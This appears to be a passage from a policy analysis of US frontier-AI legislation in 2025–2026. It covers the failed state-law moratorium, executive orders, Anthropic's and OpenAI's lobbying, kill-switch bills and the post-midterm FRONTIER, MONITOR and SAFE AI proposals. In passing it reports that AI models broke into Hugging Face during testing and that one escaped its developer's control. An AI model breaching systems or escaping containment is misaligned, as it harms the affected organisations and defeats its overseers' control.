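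The Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium at about 4:30 on the morning of 1 July, near the end of a night of amendments. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it. Cruz could not hold his own party's votes. Even he voted for removal once he had lost, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, so the margin exaggerates the opposition and is not evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

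That autumn the backers tried again to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress also treats as essential, and failed again. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, concluded that a single influential legislator can sink a controversial addition to such a bill, and thought that each last-minute attempt "burn[s] goodwill". He also wrote that Democratic leaders had been somewhat open to a deal on preemption in the autumn, but that the repeated attempts had left Democrats in Congress sceptical of good-faith offers. If he is right, rushing lost the backers some of the votes they would need to pass an ordinary bill. He had made the same criticism of their opponents, the safety advocates, in 2024.

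States kept legislating after the Senate vote. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December.

### Executive Order 14365

After failing twice in Congress, the administration turned to an executive order, as Biden had in 2023. In *Executive Order 14365*, issued on 11 December 2025, Trump (2025) told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to some of their remaining broadband money, a version of the threat that had helped to defeat the moratorium in the Senate. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules, except those on child safety, data centres or a state government's own use of AI. The exception for child safety answered one of Blackburn's objections.

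An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Leicht called this one a stopgap whose legality experts disputed, and thought long court battles might leave it with only "a vague chilling effect".

The order named only one state AI law, Colorado's, and claimed that it might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. The concern has some basis, because a system that predicts loan defaults accurately can still reject one group more often than another, and a lender that evens out the results may lose some accuracy. But the law required reasonable care, not equal results, and it had not yet taken effect.

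On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's lawsuit. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted systems designed to increase diversity. It did not say whether its new task force was behind the move (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Three days later a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Weiser, who as attorney general would have enforced the law, had been asking legislators to postpone it for a year, and he confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer.

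Colorado's haste therefore did harm outside the state. The law never bound any company, yet it gave opponents of state regulation their main example. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wants federal rules that distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". The administration would probably have found another example if Colorado had waited, since it objected to state regulation in general. But Colorado's law was easy to attack because the state's own governor and attorney general wanted to change it. The replacement consists mostly of notices and explanations, which are much closer to the transparency that the institute says it would allow.

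## The US policy window of 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic's post *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. When that deadline ran out in April 2026, Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI. Unlike most policy-window arguments, this one included a date, so it can be checked.

### How the eighteen-month forecast did

Anthropic based its deadline on how quickly models were improving. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, the scores it cited had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. On the hardest part of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, they had risen from 39 percent to 77 percent in ten months, compared with 81 percent for human experts. The company accepted that models still gave people who wanted to build weapons only slightly more help than existing software and the internet did. But a year earlier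 it had predicted real risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons within two to three years, and it now thought those risks were substantially closer.

The forecast for cyberattacks was good. In April 2026, the last of the eighteen months, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the small test network at Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic built the model, so it was partly predicting its own work. The forecast for biological weapons is harder to judge. Two months after the deadline, Dario Amodei still described biological risks as something that might soon follow.

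Anthropic was also right to fear that Congress would be too slow. It had wanted a federal law but proposed state laws as a backstop. By April 2026, California's SB 53 was in force and New York had passed the RAISE Act.

It is less clear whether the window closed, because Anthropic never described what a closed window would look like. A law passed in May 2026 would have been too late to prevent the first model with Mythos Preview's skills, but it could still have determined what tests the next model had to pass and who could use it. Anthropic evidently thought so, because it proposed a new federal law in June. The eighteen months were a good estimate of when a serious danger would arrive, but legislation was still worthwhile after they ended.

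### Amodei's defence of starting with transparency

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had supported fairly modest laws until then. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. Amodei thought laws written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Legislators could later use that information to write more precise rules.

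He thought "later" had come. He wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

The essay makes Anthropic's earlier position sound more settled than it was. In 2024 the company wrote that transparency alone would not be enough, because developers could announce weak safety practices, and suggested that regulators might set standards for those practices. Amodei also admits that transparency laws and similar measures had "felt like all that was possible". If the limit was political, the lesson is to ask for more when politicians become willing, but if too little was known, a stronger law would have been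 a mistake even if it could have passed.

Later events support him only in part. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations missed many of the strong models of 2026. But California's vetoed 2024 bill would have covered the 2026 break-ins better than SB 53, the transparency law that Anthropic helped to pass.

Transparency laws also produced less of the decisive evidence than his account suggests. His main example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic itself announced. Companies then disclosed that summer's break-ins, though SB 53 may not have required them to report these to California.

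Amodei wrote that policymakers' early responses were at least a year behind the technology. Learning first and legislating later works only if the danger grows slowly enough for legislators to catch up after they see it. He nevertheless recommended the same approach for the next stage. He thinks governments may need much harsher rules if AI threatens all of humanity, but he does not want them to write those rules yet.

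### Bills that were ready before the summer

Several members of Congress were preparing bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would override state laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had motivated her, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

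The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft published on 4 June, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Other critics, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, called it a giveaway to the industry. State attorneys general could still have sued companies that broke the new rules, but the federal government could have frozen any such case by filing its own. LawAI preferred improving the draft to waiting for a better one.

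Around the same time, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Amodei welcomed it as a small step.

Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It had five cosponsors, including Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size.

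OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two days earlier. That disclosure also drew attention to the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most advanced models. A Politico report, reproduced by Lieu's office as *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, linked the bill to the incident. But the bill's printed text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. Lieu already had a solution when the problem became news, much as Kingdon would have expected.

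House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, including one that would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### September: attention without a vote

In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. On 9 September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued for speed on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and wanted Congress to pass mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports before it adjourned. He did not name a bill, but he expected OpenAI to support any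 that materially raised safety standards, even if the company would have designed it differently.

Lehane mixed the two meanings of "window". He borrowed from his colleague Greg Brockman the idea of a "defenders window", a limited time in which people can use frontier AI to strengthen important systems before attackers have equally powerful tools. He then described a similar window in which policymakers had to create safeguards before AI outpaced their institutions. That is a prevention window, whereas the adjournment of Congress is a political deadline. Lehane gave no reason to think the next Congress would be less willing to act, which he needed to show that legislators had to act before Congress adjourned.

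For a few days a vote on AI legislation looked possible. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. On 15 September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old bill for federal evaluation of AI models. They wrote that the recent break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to computer systems. Solender (2026) described a new bipartisan caucus that planned to work on a federal AI framework in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Lieu was privately urging Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House.

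The people who controlled the timetable opposed quick action on AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should not smother innovation, and signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. The next day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and promised that nobody would stop AI during his term. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus among legislators. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as "essentially shut", six days after Gold had reported momentum for a bill.

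Herweg's distinction between agenda and decision windows fits these weeks. The break-ins and the employees' warnings put AI on the agenda, but no decision window opened because the majority's leaders would not schedule a vote. Having a text ready did not help. The FRONTIER Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Lieu's bill all existed before September and had bipartisan support. This is evidence against the premise that having a proposal ready is an advantage when a window opens, at least when the president and the Speaker oppose acting at all.

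Safety advocates were more selective than OpenAI. On 16 September, a coalition sent Senate leaders its minimum terms for a federal law in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. It also warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

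The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In 2023 the two AI safety groups had persuaded famous people to sign statements with little or no detailed policy. This time they and their allies had agreed on what a law should contain, so they could judge a bill that legislators offered in a hurry. Their terms ruled out some bills that OpenAI might have accepted.

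### Kennedy's kill switch

On the day of the coalition's letter, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to get the Senate to pass a bill within hours. The Senate already had Hawley's bill and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, but senators expected none of the three to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Kennedy told Everett and Gold that a broader AI law would be impossible before the midterms and probably for the rest of the year. He thought his own idea was the only practical one in the near term.

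Kennedy called the bill the AI Emergency Button Act. As he described it, anyone who wanted to sell an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch so that people could shut it down. The company, not the government, would decide when to use the switch. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects.

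Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, which might affect search engines and medical software. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay. According to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026), Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor.

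Paul had a point about the procedure, which would have skipped the debate in which senators settle what "advanced" means. But his objection to the scope had a fairly simple remedy, which Lieu and Moran had already written into a bill. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million of computing resources, so a small company's prescription software would be exempt. The bill would also require reports of serious incidents and allow fines of up to $20 million a day. Part of Paul's worry would remain, because a hospital's software may run on a frontier model and would stop working if that model were shut down.

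Kennedy's description suggests a more serious gap. He spoke of models that companies sell, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing tests, and one was for internal research only. If the bill's text matched his description, it might not have covered the kind of model that had alarmed the Senate. The EU's AI Act has a similar problem, but few people expected models to escape during tests when it was being negotiated in 2023, whereas senators could have read about such an escape by September 2026.

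A shutdown mechanism also helps only if the company notices the problem in time and is willing to act. That is a reason to combine it with monitoring and incident reports, as Lieu and Moran did at least in part.

Even if Paul had stayed silent, Kennedy's bill could not have become law before the election, because Johnson had ruled out action in the House. Kennedy lost little by trying, and the attempt gained some attention. The attempt also fits a warning in Anthropic's 2024 post that delay might lead to "knee-jerk regulation". But so far the Senate's rules have prevented that outcome by letting a single senator stop a bill that has skipped debate.

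### The White House acts without Congress

By the last week of September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing Congress before the election concerned consumers' electricity bills. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called the measure "relatively toothless".

On 29 September, 15 days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump issued another executive order on AI alongside an industry accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model.

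The president therefore moved sooner than Congress and may have gained more control over new models than that summer's bills would have given him. But Trump or a later president can end these measures as easily as Trump ended Biden's order. An approval system without a detailed statute also gives companies less protection against arbitrary decisions. This lack of protection helps explain the bill that Anthropic was then showing to members of Congress.

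### Anthropic's confidential draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the text was genuine and said it reflected proposals the company had been making since June. The bill addressed some of the same issues as Amodei's essay but was weaker in several respects.

Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth risk in Amodei's essay, was not on this list, although the draft dealt with it elsewhere. Companies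 could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

To stop the release, Commerce then had to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court also had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require it to consider the harm from allowing the release. Amodei had compared AI models with aircraft, but regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline flies it, while this draft let a company release a model unless the government won in court.

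Under the draft, evaluators needed no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Amodei's essay had proposed that the government authorise and inspect private evaluators, who would follow set standards. The draft gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

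The section on state laws drew some of the strongest criticism. Like the FRONTIER Act of July, the draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but not laws on child safety. It would also have gone further than the act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

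After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Poor drafting may explain the passage on courts, but it is less likely to explain the rest, because self-certified evaluators and a full court case before any blocking order are basic design choices. Anthropic was not in a great hurry either, since it had been promoting these proposals for four months. The bigger problem was that it kept the full text secret until publication. Critics found the main faults within three days, and could have found them in June if the company had released the text then. Obernolte and Trahan, by contrast, had published their draft for comment seven weeks before they introduced a bill.

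Hashim attributed the weaknesses to Anthropic's interests, describing the company as protecting itself from an administration that had treated it capriciously. Wanting such protection is reasonable, and Amodei had openly asked for safeguards against political favouritism. But a law could limit arbitrary decisions without requiring the government to win in court before acting, for example by letting a company appeal quickly after an order takes effect.

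If Congress had passed the draft in a hurry, its faults would have been hard to repair. States would have lost the power to write stronger rules without Commerce gaining it, so only another act of Congress could have raised the standard. The draft had strengths, including good rules on companies' security, and Hashim thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on models that escape containment. But he feared it would close a wide-open policy window, because members of Congress could pass it and consider the subject settled. On this reasoning, which reverses Lehane's, a promising political moment can be a reason to reject a weak bill.

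### Three stronger bills after the midterms

Democrats began preparing before the election. In early October a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, Maria Cantwell, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, published a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

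Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session before then.

By 4 December there were three more ambitious proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. They had released an outline of it on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

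All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them in their newsletter, Transformer.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
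| Control over release | The government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Limits on the pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | The government can require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Under the act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would cover the kind of model that escaped in July. CAISI, the government's testing body, could require companies to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

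The coalition's September letter provides tests for judging the bills. All three bills require evaluations and leave states free to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act fails the coalition's main test because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. But Green-Lowe estimates that a popular bill takes six to nine months to pass. If Congress only took up the bill in January 2027, it would become law between July and October, and most of it would start between January and April 2029. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the next president would probably have to implement it.

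### What companies gained from urging speed

In September OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a quick federal law. The most developed comprehensive bill was the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Two months after the midterms, a company could expect a Congress much less likely to override state laws. None of the bills under consideration in December would free developers from stronger state rules, and two of them would be considerably stricter than the July bill.

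Lehane's post contains some evidence against a purely selfish reading. He supported letting states legislate until Congress acted, and he wrote that making state rules consistent should not mean freezing them. He also asked for a duty to notify organisations when a model breaks into their systems, which OpenAI's own models had just done. He announced support for four California bills, some of which OpenAI had not previously endorsed. However, the legislature had already passed all four, so the company's support could influence only Governor Newsom's decision whether to sign them.

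In the post where he called the danger a hoax, Trump asked when business leaders had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them. This is a different argument for the companies' sincerity, though he drew another conclusion from it. He assumed that the regulation would be severe, but Lehane wanted rules for a handful of well-funded laboratories, which can afford audits more easily than most companies. Anthropic's draft shows how much a company's idea of binding regulation can differ from that of safety advocates.

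A company that would benefit from fast legislation can still be right to argue for it. Employees who warned about their companies' products also wanted action, and they had less to gain. But when a company has such an interest, legislators should ask which bill it wants passed quickly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses to the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills will be better evidence of their motives than their general support for regulation was, because these bills would let the government stop a release without first winning in court.

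### Better text or lost months

The federal bills of December are stronger than those of September. A law passed in September could have had faults that soon became apparent. As introduced, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, so its government evaluation would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the Illinois law that requires annual independent audits. Kennedy's bill might not have covered models that a company was still testing.

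But the delay came from a majority in the House that would not vote and that voters then replaced. Nobody in Congress chose to wait for experts to finish their analysis. The summer's incidents and the election strengthened the bills more than any new research on which rules work best. The arguments over overriding state laws, for instance, hardly changed between June and December, but supporters of the override lost much of their bargaining power. The improvement is therefore evidence that a later window can be better than an earlier one, but weaker evidence that time for analysis produces better laws.

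The history also counts against the premise that windows for AI rules rarely return. Schumer's 2023 forums ended without a law, but three years later the subject came back with more public concern and more detailed proposals. That year, journalists reported a closing window in September and a serious opportunity in December. Everett and Gold were right about the chance of a vote before the midterms, which was all they had claimed. An advocate who took their headline as a reason to accept any available bill would have given up too much.

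The bills may have lost Republican support by missing September. Obernolte led the FRONTIER Act in July with other Republican sponsors. He is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. A stronger bill that never becomes law would be worth less than the July bill, unless the July bill's override of state laws would do more harm than its audits would do good.

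The loss of time is easier to estimate. No comprehensive bill could have passed in September, given Johnson's and Trump's opposition, so Congress could not really have used the months since then. Even if it could have, the time lost would be shorter than the 18-month waiting period its members now propose in the SAFE AI Act. Had the Act become law at the end of September 2026, most of it would have started in March 2028, nine to thirteen months earlier than on Green-Lowe's estimate. Some of the waiting period is necessary, since the regulator must hire evaluators and write standards, and an agency that is not ready can fall behind, as CISA did with its long-delayed rule on cyber incidents. But CAISI already tests models, and the Super Intelligence Force expects developers to have outside auditors by the end of this month. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy could let CAISI begin compulsory tests early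 and keep the longer delay for the parts that need new staff and rules.
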